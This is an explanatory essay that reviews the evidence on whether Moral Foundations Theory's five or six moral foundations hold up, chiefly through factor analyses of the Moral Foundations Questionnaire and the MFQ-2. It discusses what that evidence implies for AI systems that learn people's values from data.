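# Do human moral judgments form a few discrete foundations? The evidence, and what it means for learning values from data

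## The theory, the questionnaire and the question for value learning

Moral Foundations Theory is a theory in social psychology about where moral judgments come from. Its developers, Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and their colleagues, hold that people are born prepared to react to certain social situations with quick feelings of approval or disapproval, and that each culture builds its own morality from those reactions. They call each set of reactions a foundation. The best-known list has five. Care covers suffering and cruelty, fairness covers cheating and reciprocity, loyalty covers standing by one's group or betraying it, and authority covers rank, obedience and respect. Purity, which some papers call sanctity, covers disgust, contamination and the rules about food and sex that many religions keep.

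Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment comes in these kinds. Much of the research uses one questionnaire, and its authors wrote the questions with the five foundations in mind. If the answers fall into roughly five groups, the reason may be that people have five kinds of moral concern, or just that the questions were written that way.

The answer matters for value learning, which means inferring what people value from their choices, judgments or words so that an AI system can act on it. Suppose a shopping assistant has ordered a family's groceries for months, and its records contain no pork. If the family avoids pork because pigs suffer on farms, the assistant should probably leave out veal as well. If the reason is religious purity, beef may be fine, but sweets made with pork gelatin are not. If they keep up the habit out of loyalty to a grandmother, they might not mind buying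 bacon for a visiting friend. The purchases look the same in every case, so to predict new choices, the assistant needs an assumption about which concerns people have and which choices go together. Its builder could use the five foundations as that assumption. This could let the assistant learn from fewer examples if people's values do divide that way, but if they don't, it will misread the evidence and carry the mistake into new cases.

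### From one foundation to five

In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) begin their history with Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist who reduced morality to justice in the late 1960s. He thought that children everywhere learn to see things from other people's point of view, and with practice come to understand what makes a rule fair. He placed respect for authority and loyalty to the group in a middle stage that people ought to outgrow. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that an ethic of care does not derive from justice, and Kohlberg eventually conceded the point. But both still took morality to be about how individuals treat one another.

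The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought that this described secular Western societies and left out much of the rest of the world. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) retells an example from his research in India, where Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death. It is hard to say whom the haircut harms or cheats. Shweder proposed that people around the world talk about morality in terms of one or more of three ethics: autonomy (harm, rights, justice), community (duty, respect, loyalty) and divinity (purity, sanctity, sin). Alan Fiske, another anthropologist, had meanwhile sorted social relationships into four models, called communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. Haidt had worked with both men and wanted to combine their schemes, but the three ethics and four models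 did not fit together neatly.

Haidt and Joseph (2004) therefore started again from a wider reading list. In *Intuitive ethics*, they took five works by other scholars: two on what all human societies share, two on how they vary and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the situations that, according to each work, people or chimpanzees clearly approve or disapprove of, and counted how many works included each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity based on their own and others' research, because so many traditional societies moralize eating, bathing, sex and the handling of corpses. They supposed that each of the four had a module behind it, a small piece of mental machinery that evolution shaped to deal with a recurring problem. A module can respond to far more than the problem it evolved for. On their account, the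 suffering module evolved to respond to the distress of one's own child, and now also responds to baby seals on television.

That makes four foundations. The 2004 essay mentions group loyalty only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth, although the theory's creators later credited the essay with all five. *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) lists all five. A tally of five books is thin evidence for a list of human universals, and the books were not a random sample, since Shweder and Fiske each wrote or co-wrote one of them. Still, committing to a list before collecting answers has an advantage, because the answers can then show that the list is wrong, which is harder when researchers derive the list from the answers.

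Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, say openly that they worked in this order. They contrast it with older research on values, in which psychologists measured many values and then looked for groups among them. They wanted to apply the list to American politics. In one of their four studies, 1,613 people rated how much various concerns mattered to their moral decisions. In another, thousands of website visitors said how much money it would take for them to kick a dog in the head, renounce their citizenship or do similar things. The other two studies measured agreement with moral statements and word use in sermons. Liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five foundations. The difference was one of degree, since liberals on average did not rate loyalty,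 authority or purity as irrelevant. The paper also introduced the term "individualizing foundations" for care and fairness, because they protect individuals, and "binding foundations" for loyalty, authority and purity, because they hold groups together.

### Four claims and five criteria

Graham and colleagues summarize the theory in four claims and say it must be rejected if psychologists disprove or generally abandon any one of them.

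Nativism is the claim that evolution has written a "first draft" of the moral mind. Innate here means "organized in advance of experience", so experience can still revise the draft. Graham and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes. The monkeys became afraid of snakes after watching one video of an adult monkey taking fright at a plastic snake, but a video of a monkey taking fright at plastic flowers did not make them afraid of flowers. Graham and colleagues think that children learn revenge easily and love of enemies with difficulty for a similar reason, but the experiment was about snakes, so its application to morality is an analogy.

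Cultural learning is the claim that each society edits the draft as its children grow up, and can suppress a foundation almost entirely. For example, hunter-gatherers tend to stop would-be leaders from gaining power, yet hierarchies appear quickly once such groups take up farming.

Intuitionism is the claim that moral judgments arise as fast feelings and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards. Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and studied the reasons they gave. Haidt and Joseph reply that most people decide within a second or two and then look for reasons.

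The last claim is pluralism, which holds that there are many foundations because human groups faced many recurring social problems. Graham and colleagues say that there may be 5 foundations, or 27, or 74, or 122, but certainly more than one. Evidence against the list of five therefore does not refute the theory. But pluralism is much less useful than the list to a builder who has to decide which categories to put into a system, and Graham and colleagues expected to revise the list.

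Critics called the list arbitrary, so Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for calling something a foundation, modelled on the psychologist Paul Ekman's criteria for basic emotions. They regard fairness as an excellent example. Purity has the weakest evidence of being innate, so the two make a useful comparison.

| Criterion | Fairness | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| People commonly judge third parties by it | Gossip about cheats and free-riders is everywhere | Many societies condemn breaches of food and sex taboos |
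| Violations set off automatic feelings | Brain imaging picks up rapid emotional reactions to being cheated | Stories about sexual violations provoke such reactions |
| It is widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal | Nobody has found a society where reciprocity is not an important moral concern | Anthropologists report purity concerns widely |
| There is evidence of innate preparedness | Infants notice when one person treats others unfairly; the evidence from primates is in dispute | As of 2013, none from infants or other primates |
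| An existing evolutionary model explains its advantage | Reciprocal altruism: returning favours and punishing cheats pays | Disgust protects against disease |

Evidence of innate preparedness matters most, because a concern can be universal without being innate. All societies have found ways to carry water, as Graham and colleagues point out, and perhaps they all invented fairness in the same way, as a sensible answer to a common problem. Graham and colleagues explain the gap in the evidence for purity by suggesting that purity evolved most recently, possibly together with religion. That may be true, but it is a presumption and doesn't supply the missing evidence.

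A candidate that meets all five criteria must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list, but Graham and colleagues offer only an example of this, with no general test. In 2013 they denied that equality was a foundation because equal shares are just what is fair when everyone has contributed equally. Ten years later Atari and colleagues, including Haidt and Graham, split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution), which brought the number of foundations to six. The change may well be an improvement, but the five criteria did not require it, and they give little help in deciding where one foundation stops and the next begins. A learner that has to assign each new case to a category depends on those boundaries.

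### The questionnaire and how researchers analyse it

Most of this work uses the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, or MFQ, by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), who formally published it in 2011. It has 30 scored items. In the first 15, on relevance, people rate from 0 to 5 how much a consideration bears on their decisions about right and wrong, such as "Whether or not someone was cruel" for care. The other 15 are judgments, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn", with which people agree or disagree on a six-point scale. Each foundation has three items of each kind, so its score runs from 0 to 30. Two further items detect people who are not paying attention. For example, someone who rates being good at math as highly relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the items. Politically moderate Americans average about 20 on care and on fairness, about 16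 on loyalty and on authority, and between 12 and 13 on purity.

The two halves measure somewhat different things. Graham, Haidt and Nosek describe relevance ratings as "self-theories", people's own beliefs about how they judge. Someone can sincerely rate loyalty as irrelevant and still be furious when a friend takes a rival's side. The judgment items come closer to measuring actual moral opinions, but they are also self-reports. Neither half records how a person reacts to a wrong as it happens, which is a real limitation because the theory attributes moral judgment mostly to fast intuitions.

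When many people fill in the questionnaire, their answers show patterns. Those who rate cruelty as very relevant may also rate care for the weak highly, while their views on chastity vary more or less independently. Factor analysis is a family of methods for describing such patterns with a small number of variables. A factor is an unobserved variable that the analyst assumes to explain why answers to several questions rise and fall together across people. A loading measures how strongly one question is linked to one factor. A person's position on a factor predicts their answer about cruelty well if the cruelty question has a high loading on that factor, and hardly at all if the loading is near zero.

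In exploratory factor analysis, a computer searches for a few factors that together nearly reproduce the correlations in the answers, without the analyst assigning questions to factors beforehand. The analyst then looks at the loadings to see which questions group together. Atari and colleagues used this method on their first pool of new questions to identify the underlying factors and how each question related to them, according to the supplement to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. The method still requires judgment, because the analyst decides how many factors to keep and whether to let them correlate with one another, and someone has to interpret each group of questions and give it a name, such as "care".

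In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst fixes the grouping in advance, such as six questions under care and another six under fairness, and tests how well a model with that grouping reproduces the correlations. The analyst can also use this procedure to compare groupings. Graham and colleagues found in 2011 that a model with five factors fit better than a model with two (individualizing and binding) or one. However, as Atari and colleagues acknowledge, the fit of the five-factor model has stayed well below the usual standards.

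Both methods rely on differences between people's answers. If every respondent gave cruelty the top rating, that question would correlate with no other question and no factor could account for it, however strong the human aversion to cruelty is. Both methods can also group only the questions that are on the questionnaire.

### Three meanings of "there are five foundations"

The sentence "there are five foundations" can mean at least three things, and the researchers who proposed the theory have written as if they meant each of them at different times.

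The claim that morality has five foundations can mean that five headings conveniently summarize people's answers to moral questions. Graham and colleagues compare the search for foundations to counting planets: millions of objects orbit the sun, but astronomers call only a few of them planets. Similarly, many parts of human nature affect moral judgment, and they see their task as picking out the ones most helpful for understanding moral thought and disagreement. On this reading, the number of foundations is partly a matter of taste, and people can disagree about it without anyone being wrong. Ravi Iyer, one of the chapter's authors, doubted that loyalty and authority were worth separating, and outsiders have proposed adding foundations such as liberty, ownership and the avoidance of waste.

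It can also mean that people differ on five dimensions. Graham, Haidt and Nosek consider the theory's ability to place people and ideologies "along five dimensions" one of its strengths. This is a stronger claim, because it implies that five numbers capture most of the variation in people's moral answers and that fewer would lose something important. Factor analysis is the natural tool for testing it.

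The strongest version of the claim is that each human mind contains five distinct mechanisms. The modules proposed in 2004 were mechanisms of this kind, and in 2009 the foundations were still "psychological systems" that make some stories and practices more appealing to a child than others. Graham and colleagues softened this a little in 2013 by allowing that one can accept the theory without accepting modules. To test for mechanisms, researchers need to study processes within individuals, for example with experiments that shift one kind of judgment without changing the others, or with studies of infants and of the brain.

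Haidt and Joseph likened foundations to taste receptors, and their analogy shows how much these meanings can differ. The tongue has five kinds of receptor, for sweet, sour, salt, bitter and umami, and nearly everyone has all of them. But a survey of favourite dishes would be unlikely to produce five matching factors. People who like miso soup probably also like pickled plums and grilled eel, because they grew up on Japanese food. That factor would be real, and a restaurant could use it to predict orders, but there is no receptor for Japanese food. So the number of dimensions need not match the number of mechanisms, and a dimension can exist without a mechanism of its own. Politics could produce a factor in moral judgments in the same way. People who have absorbed one party's outlook might answer alike about soldiers, chastity and tradition because those opinions tend to go together in their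 society.

A factor model that fits well supports the claim about dimensions but does not settle the claim about mechanisms. Evidence that infants dislike unfair treatment supports a mechanism for fairness, but it doesn't show how many dimensions are needed to describe the moral differences among adults. If scores on the five foundations predict how people vote, the five-part summary is useful, but a summary with four or seven parts might predict votes just as well. For the shopping assistant, dimensions would be enough to guess a customer's unseen preferences from those of similar people. They would be a poor guide in a country where nobody had checked that the same dimensions hold, and a builder would then want evidence of mechanisms that all humans share.

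### Rival accounts

Kurt Gray and his colleagues hold that moral judgment has a single template, in which one party intentionally harms another. Sam Harris made the related suggestion that people offended by the desecration of a Qur'an almost surely believe somebody will suffer for it, in this world or the next. Graham and colleagues object that such accounts stretch the word "harm" to cover anything people think is bad.

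Another rival, the morality-as-cooperation theory of Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, also divides morality into several kinds, but bases them on the different problems of cooperation that moral rules solve. *Separate and unequal*, a study of how people judge others by their conduct, takes domains such as family, reciprocity, bravery, deference and property from this theory and from Fiske's relational models. These domains only partly overlap with the five foundations. One can also accept that morality has distinct kinds but doubt that the five foundations are the right ones. According to *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, the evidence for five foundations is mixed, but important distinctions remain between norms of harm, fairness and loyalty.

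Morality may also have no fixed kinds. Haidt and Joseph call this the empiricist approach and reject it. On this view, children learn their morality from the people around them, with at most some general learning ability built in, and cultures resemble one another because they all have to share resources, raise children and settle disputes. A value learner could still find regularities in what one community condemns, but it would have to check whether they hold in each new community.

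## How well the five-factor model fits

If people differ on five moral dimensions, five factors should reproduce the correlations between their answers to the MFQ. Researchers have tested this in many countries. The five-factor model usually fits better than the other models they try, but its fit is usually still poor.

### The model and two ways to score it

Take a person's answer to one question, such as how relevant cruelty is to right and wrong. In the five-factor model this answer has three parts: the average answer, the person's position on the care factor multiplied by the question's loading, and a remainder that belongs to this question alone. The remainder covers random error and anything peculiar to the wording. If all 30 answers arise in this way, the covariances between them must follow the equation

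Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

Here Σ is the table of covariances between the questions. A covariance is a correlation that keeps the original units. Λ is the table of loadings, with a row for each question and a column for each factor, and Λᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Φ holds the variances and covariances of the factors. Θ holds the variances of the remainders, called unique variances.

The model sets most of Λ to zero, because each question may load only on its own foundation. Suppose that two care questions have loadings of 0.6 and 0.5, and that every variable has a variance of 1. The model then implies a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between them. If the second were a fairness question, and the care and fairness factors correlated at 0.4, the implied correlation would be 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12. A computer searches for the loadings and factor correlations that bring all 435 implied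 correlations as close as possible to the observed ones, but it cannot change one implied correlation without changing others. For example, pride in one's country's history is a loyalty question, and obeying a commanding officer is an authority question. If these two correlate more strongly than loyalty and authority questions generally do, the model cannot reproduce the extra correlation, which becomes part of the misfit.

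The 30 questions have 465 variances and covariances. The model uses 70 numbers to reproduce them: 30 loadings, 30 unique variances and 10 correlations between factors. The difference, 395, is the model's degrees of freedom (df). The computer also reports a chi-square (χ²), which grows with the leftovers and with the number of respondents. If the model were exactly right, χ² would be about as large as df, so the excess, χ² − df, is a measure of misfit. Both of the common fit indices start from it:

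RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of respondents. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no question correlates with any other, so the model has 435 degrees of freedom. Both formulas replace a negative excess with zero. By the usual conventions, a model fits well if its RMSEA is at most 0.06 and its CFI is at least 0.95.

In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) gave the MFQ to students and other volunteers in Britain and kept 2,039 attentive respondents. The five-factor model had a χ² of 4752.32, which exceeds its 395 degrees of freedom by 4357.32. Dividing this excess by 395 × 2,038 gives 0.0054, and the square root of that is an RMSEA of 0.074. This is a little over the limit, and some researchers would call it fair. However, the CFI was only 0.724, which means the model's excess was still 27.6%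 of the baseline's excess of about 15,800.

The two indices disagree because they compare the leftovers with different things. RMSEA depends on the size of the leftovers, averaged over degrees of freedom and people. CFI depends on their size relative to the correlations to be explained, which were weak in these data. Even the baseline model, which sets every correlation to zero, has an RMSEA of about 0.133. So a model can have fairly small leftovers and still miss a large part of the pattern. If the five-factor model had an RMSEA exactly at the 0.06 limit, its CFI would have been about 0.82. To reach a CFI of 0.95, it would have needed an RMSEA of about 0.031.

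Some researchers conclude that CFI is uninformative in such cases, and a common rule of thumb is to disregard it when the baseline model's RMSEA is below 0.158. This is partly justified, because residuals of the same size lower CFI more when the questions correlate weakly. But the theory includes a claim about which moral concerns go together. If they go together only weakly, and the model still misses over a quarter of the little there is to explain, the data offer that claim little support, even if RMSEA is good.

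### The record since 2011

Graham, Nosek and colleagues, who developed the questionnaire, ran the first large test in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011). They used online responses from 34,476 people, most of them in Western countries. They compared models with one to six factors, including a hierarchical model in which individualizing and binding factors sit above the five factors. The five-factor model fit best, with an RMSEA of 0.046 and a CFI of 0.824.

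Later studies repeated the comparison elsewhere. The figures below are for the five-factor model on the 30-item questionnaire. Most come from *Correction* (Zakharin and Bates, 2024), which replaced a faulty table of earlier results in their 2021 paper. The row for British internet users comes from *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire* (Harper and Rhodes, 2021).

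| Sample | People | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, three samples | 1,432 | 0.104 | 0.850 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | 0.063 | 0.829 |
| United States, online | 26,014 | 0.048 | 0.824 |
| Finland, national sample | 874 | 0.078 | 0.749 |
| UK, internet users | 322 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| UK, Edinburgh volunteers | 2,039 | 0.074 | 0.724 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | 0.068 | 0.681 |
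| Hungary, students | 403 | 0.091 | 0.681 |
| Sweden, students | 540 | 0.072 | 0.679 |

No sample comes near a CFI of 0.95. How the samples rank also depends heavily on the index. Turkey has the best CFI in the table and the worst RMSEA, while Sweden has the worst CFI and a middling RMSEA. If both teams fit the standard model, the formulas for the two indices imply a baseline RMSEA of about 0.26 in Turkey and 0.12 in Sweden. Either the Turkish answers correlated much more strongly than the Swedish ones, giving the factors more to explain, or the two teams estimated their models in different ways. Anyone ranking countries by how well the theory fits them should first check which explanation is right.

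### Better than the rivals, but not good

In Turkey, New Zealand and Sweden, as in the 2011 study, the five-factor model fit better than the alternatives the researchers tried. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the one-factor and two-factor models are special cases of the five-factor model in which some or all of the factors correlate perfectly and so behave as one. The five-factor model can always fit as well as these simpler models, and in practice it nearly always fits at least slightly better. Fit indices and similar criteria penalize extra parameters, but with thousands of respondents the penalty is small.

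The improvement was small in the Edinburgh data. Going from two factors to five lowered χ² from 5,148 to 4,752 and raised the CFI from 0.699 to 0.724, so most of the misfit remained. The gain was larger in an American sample from 2018 that Zakharin and Bates reanalysed, where the CFI rose from 0.698 to 0.801. Five factors clearly fit better there, though a CFI of 0.801 is still poor.

Researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from numbers like these. Davies, Sibley and Liu (2014), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, ran the first independent test, on the New Zealand sample in the table. They compared the five-factor model with models of one, two and three factors and with the hierarchical model. They called the five-factor model's fit reasonable and concluded that it "holds in New Zealand". Zakharin and Bates count the same CFI of 0.829 as unsatisfactory.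 Choosing the thresholds before seeing the data can limit this latitude. *Murky morality*, a master's thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, did so, and the models missed the thresholds, although the estimates were in the direction the theory predicts.

The best-fitting model in a study can still fit poorly. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave 1,496 students in Ghent, Belgium, a Dutch translation of the short, 20-item MFQ. The CFI was 0.52 with one factor, 0.65 with two, and 0.72 with three. The software could not find a stable five-factor solution because the fairness and purity factors correlated too highly, which is surprising because the theory puts them in opposite groups. De Buck and Pauwels kept the three-factor model for their next analysis but acknowledged that its fit was poor.

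The same students also answered the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, the 2009 study's questions about doing wrong for money. The five-factor model fit their answers quite well, with a CFI of 0.94 and an RMSEA of 0.06, but a single factor already reached 0.90 and 0.07. When De Buck and Pauwels merged the foundations into three groups, the correlations between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. A student who would not kick a dog for any money would probably refuse the other offers as well. Five factors can therefore nearly meet the usual standards for good fit even when one factor fits almost as well. So although a low CFI counts against the five-factor model, a high one would not have been enough to establish five separate dimensions.

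### Repairing the model

Zakharin and Bates thought the questionnaire had a structure that nobody had yet described properly. They split their sample at random into a training half and a holdout half. They built a better model on the training half by adding to the five-factor model step by step, then tested it on the holdout half.

| Model | Parameters | CFI, training half | CFI, holdout half | CFI, Chinese students |
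|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five foundations | 100 | 0.724 (both halves together) | – | 0.607 |
| + two format factors | 130 | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.794 |
| + binding and individualizing factors | 161 | 0.901 | 0.883 | 0.835 |
| + two new foundations | 172 | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.871 |
| + a left–right factor | 202 | 0.950 | 0.936 | 0.911 |
| + a general factor | 232 | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.932 |

These parameter counts include the 30 average answers, which is why the five-factor model has 100 here and not 70.

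The first step accounts for the MFQ's two question formats, relevance ratings and judgments. Some people give high relevance ratings to everything, which makes the relevance answers correlate for a reason unrelated to morality. Zakharin and Bates therefore let every question load on a factor for its format as well as on its foundation. This step improved the fit more than any other, although the format factors have no moral content.

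Zakharin and Bates next added two broader factors, individualizing and binding. Earlier hierarchical models had placed these above the foundations, so they could influence answers only through the foundations. Zakharin and Bates linked them directly to the questions. In their model, a person's general group-mindedness can affect their answers to all 18 binding questions, separately from their particular views on loyalty, authority or purity.

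They changed the foundations themselves only at this point. In the leftovers from the training half, they noticed two clusters of questions. The first, which they called loyalty to country, took two questions from loyalty and one from authority. These were about love of country, pride in its history and a soldier's duty to obey orders. The second, which they called sanctity, took two questions from purity and one from authority. These were about God's approval, chastity and the different roles of men and women. Purity kept its other four questions, which concern disgusting or unnatural acts. The remaining loyalty questions became loyalty to clan, meaning family and community, and the remaining authority questions became hierarchy. Care and fairness each kept all six of their questions, so the final model has seven foundations.

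A value learner would make different predictions about people under the two models. For example, an assistant might learn that its user is proud of their country's history, and need to predict whether the user would lend money to a brother who has behaved badly. The five-foundation model treats patriotism and helping a brother as matters of loyalty, so the user's pride is evidence that they would lend the money. Under the seven-foundation model, it is much weaker evidence about the loan and better evidence of whether the user thinks soldiers should obey orders.

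The last two factors span the whole questionnaire. The first has positive loadings on care and fairness questions and negative ones on authority and purity questions. Its largest loadings, about −0.54, are on respect for authority, separate roles for men and women, and national pride. Zakharin and Bates interpret it as political orientation, from left to right, though they cannot rule out that it reflects people's wish to look good. The second has positive loadings on every question. It might reflect general moral concern or just a habit of agreeing. The MFQ has no reversed questions, where agreeing would indicate less moral concern, so there is no way to tell which.

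### Keeping five, or going down to three

In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) made only the first of these repairs. They analysed answers from 464,229 people in five samples, using a bifactor model, in which each question loads on both a foundation and a factor for its format. This greatly improved the fit and kept the theory's five domains. It also changed how strongly the foundations correlated with various attitudes, styles of thinking and moral decisions, so published correlations with MFQ scores may partly reflect the format of the questions. Wormley and colleagues leave open what, if anything, the format factors measure beyond format.

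In a smaller 2019 study, Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, who proposed the theory of morality as cooperation, had already added format factors to the five-factor model. They reached a CFI of 0.91 with 1,042 people in Britain. Because this was still too low, they rejected the MFQ as a valid measure. They had a stake in this conclusion because they were offering a rival questionnaire, but Zakharin and Bates also needed much more than format factors to raise the CFI above 0.95.

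Harper and Rhodes settled on three factors instead of five. They gave 428 British people, recruited online around the Brexit referendum, the full MFQ and nine extra questions about liberty. To decide how many factors to keep, they used parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real data with those that turn up by chance in random data. It pointed to five factors, but these did not match the five foundations. The first combined authority and purity questions with some about loyalty to one's country, the second combined care and fairness, and the third consisted of liberty questions. The fourth rested on two loyalty questions that also loaded on the first, and the fifth had only three questions. Harper and Rhodes dropped the last two and called the others traditionalism, compassion and liberty. They acknowledge that this departs from the parallel analysis, and justify it by the need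 for a simple and coherent measure.

Harper and Rhodes then tested the three clusters on 322 other people. The CFI was 0.77, against 0.73 for the original five foundations, so neither model was close to fitting. The three-cluster model's CFI rose to 0.87 after they removed questions that fit poorly, leaving 18. Comparing 0.87 with 0.73 is unfair, because the higher figure comes from a shortened questionnaire and they chose which questions to cut using data from the same 322 people. Correlations between the ordinary foundation scores in this sample are better evidence for their view. They show a large division between care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and purity on the other. Loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at between 0.63 and 0.73, and care with fairness at 0.59, but fairness correlated with loyalty at only 0.05.

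Harper and Rhodes also used the scores to predict which side people would take if Britain repeated the referendum. The three new scores, together with age, sex and political ideology, classified 85.7% of people correctly. A model with scores for the five foundations and liberty classified 85.9%. Six moral scores were hardly better than three, although people's stated ideology probably accounted for much of the accuracy of both models.

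### Bad measurement or extra parameters

These repairs have two possible interpretations. People may differ on the dimensions the theory describes, or on similar ones, and the MFQ may measure them badly. Or the structure may be wrong and appear to fit only because researchers have added enough parameters to account for the remaining misfit.

Careless answers and vague questions lower the loadings, but the unique variances absorb random error, so noise alone does not make a factor model fit badly. The first interpretation, bad measurement, therefore requires systematic error shared by several questions, such as error from the two question formats. When researchers analysed only the 15 relevance questions, the five-factor model reached a CFI of 0.94 in both Western and non-Western samples from a large replication project, according to the corrected table. Using only one format seems to remove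 much of the problem, although three short questions per factor also leave fewer places for misfit to arise.

Care and fairness survived with all their questions, which also supports the theory. For the binding foundations, a defender could say that some questions are poor measures of their intended foundation. A question about a soldier obeying orders, for example, may bring the nation to mind as much as authority. Better questions might then restore the original foundation. This is plausible, but the leftover questions could just as easily mean that patriotism is a separate moral concern that the theory missed.

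Critics who favour the second interpretation can point to the size of the final model, in which every question loads on five factors: a foundation, a format, one of the two broad groups, the left–right factor and the general factor. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues argue that counting free parameters does not fully capture a model's fitting propensity, meaning its ability to fit very different patterns of data. The usual penalties for extra parameters may therefore be too lenient on some models. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* used artificial data on psychiatric symptoms and diagnoses, generated from a model with correlated factors plus complications that the models under test left out. When the correlated-factors model was compared with bifactor models, fit indices failed more often than not to identify it as the true one. The same bias could favour the broad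 factors of Zakharin and Bates and the format factors of Wormley and colleagues.

The holdout test answers part of this criticism. Splitting off the two new foundations added 11 parameters and lowered χ² by about 147 in the training half, whereas useless parameters would have lowered it by about 11. The gain was about 153 in the holdout half, where it should have shrunk if Zakharin and Bates had been fitting chance patterns in the training half. Each of the other steps also improved the fit in the holdout half, and the models ranked in the same order in all four outside samples, including the Chinese one. Answers to the questions about country, for example, are correlated in ways that the five foundations leave out.

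Zakharin and Bates estimated all 232 parameters afresh in each sample, so their replication shows that the same arrangement of factors works again, but not that the loadings stay the same. A stricter test, and a more useful one for a value learner, would take the loadings from one group of people and measure how well they predict another group's answers. Only the largest of the four outside samples met Zakharin and Bates's criterion of 0.95 for the TLI, a relative of CFI that penalizes complex models more, although the paper's abstract reports good fit in all four. The TLI was 0.951 in that sample, 0.939 in the training half and 0.927 in the holdout half. In China it was 0.887, and the CFI of 0.932 was also too low. Zakharin and Bates suggest that culture or translation may be responsible.

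Support for seven foundations is weaker than the final CFI would imply. The published sequence has no model that keeps the five original foundations and adds all the same broad factors, so it is hard to tell how much the two extra foundations contribute beyond those factors. Adding the two foundations raised the CFI by 0.017 in the training half of Zakharin and Bates's data. The format factors and the other broad factors account for nearly all the rest of the rise from 0.724 to 0.963. It seems that the added factors describe real regularities in the answers, but that good fit has not settled how many foundations there are. Three teams used the same 30 questions, one of them adding nine more, and arrived at five foundations, seven foundations, and three broad clusters.

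A holdout sample also has a limitation, because it contains new people but the same questions. One loyalty question asks about showing "a lack of loyalty", and another about betraying one's group. Answers to these two would correlate in almost any sample because the questions ask nearly the same thing. Researchers need different questions to separate patterns in people's moral views from patterns caused by the wording. De Buck and Pauwels therefore discourage further use of the short MFQ and recommend independent tests of its 2023 successor, the MFQ-2.

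## Whether the structure was written into the questions

The MFQ-2 fits better than the MFQ, as it should if its questions are better. But Atari and colleagues also had to choose among the questions they wrote, and the way researchers choose questions can produce the factors they are looking for. The MFQ-2 is a good case for checking this because they published all 116 questions they started with, many of the loadings, and most of their reasons for cutting the list to 36.

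### The charge

The suspicion amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The questionnaire's authors settled on the foundations first and wrote each question for one of them.
2. Questions written for the same foundation resemble one another in topic and wording, and people give similar answers to similar questions.
3. The authors then dropped questions that did not go with their own group, or that went with several groups.
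4. Questions written and chosen in this way will form about as many factors as the authors had categories, whether or not morality has such kinds.

If all this is true, finding six factors is very little evidence that there are six moral kinds. It isn't evidence against them either, because researchers who had guessed the true kinds would write similar questions and get a similar result.

Everyone agrees that the foundations came before the data. Atari and colleagues say their first study was meant to define the "top-down structure" of the questionnaire, and they define the six foundations before presenting any data. They had reasons for the list, including earlier research that separated equality from proportionality. The other premises of the argument that the structure was written into the questions still need checking.

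### From 116 questions to 36

The cuts took four rounds, each with new respondents.

| Round | Respondents | Questions | Main grounds for cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 840 in India and the US | 116 → 90 | Weak loading on the question's own foundation; comments from respondents and authors |
| 1b | 971 in India, the US and Iran | 90 → 71 | Lopsided answers, repetition, weak loadings |
| 1c | 1,549 in the US, Ecuador and China | 71 → 50, including one new question | Weak loadings, repetition, results of a network analysis |
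| 2 | 3,902 in 19 other countries | 50 → 36 | Loadings on more than one foundation; repetition |

In the first three rounds, Atari and colleagues did most of their factor analysis on one foundation's questions at a time. For example, they fitted a single factor to the questions written for care and looked for questions with low loadings on it. This method can show that a question does not belong with the others in its group, but not that it belongs with a different group or that several rejected questions belong together.

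This mattered for questions about need. The pool for proportionality included four questions on giving more to people or places that need more, such as "The government should aid unfortunate families more than well-off ones." Among Americans, these four had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 with the old MFQ fairness score, while none of the other proportionality questions got above 0.26. So people who cared about fairness in the old sense tended to care about need. But most of the pool was about merit, which is different from need, and all four questions were dropped in the first round. Perhaps need would not have formed its own factor anyway, but the procedure did not allow for one.

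The researchers also checked how well each new question correlated with the old questionnaire's score for its foundation, which helped carry the old categories into the new questionnaire.

Atari and colleagues usually analysed each foundation's questions separately, but in round 1b, after most of that round's cuts, they analysed all 73 remaining questions together. A method for choosing the number of factors gave five to seven, depending on the settings, and they chose six. The factors mostly matched the foundations, but the loyalty questions split between two factors. Seven questions about one's country formed a strong factor, with loadings from 0.55 to 0.93. Three questions about loyalty to one's family had loadings of only 0.16 to 0.26 on that factor, and loaded instead on the factor for respect for authority and elders, at 0.35 to 0.42. Zakharin and Bates had found a similar division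 between country and family in the old questionnaire. In the next round, a network analysis of the 71 questions put loyalty and authority in one cluster.

Atari and colleagues kept loyalty and authority as separate foundations. They dropped only two questions because of the joint analysis and removed the family questions later. The finished questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has no question about loyalty to one's family. It has a question about the strength of a sports team in place of the pool's question about the strength of a family.

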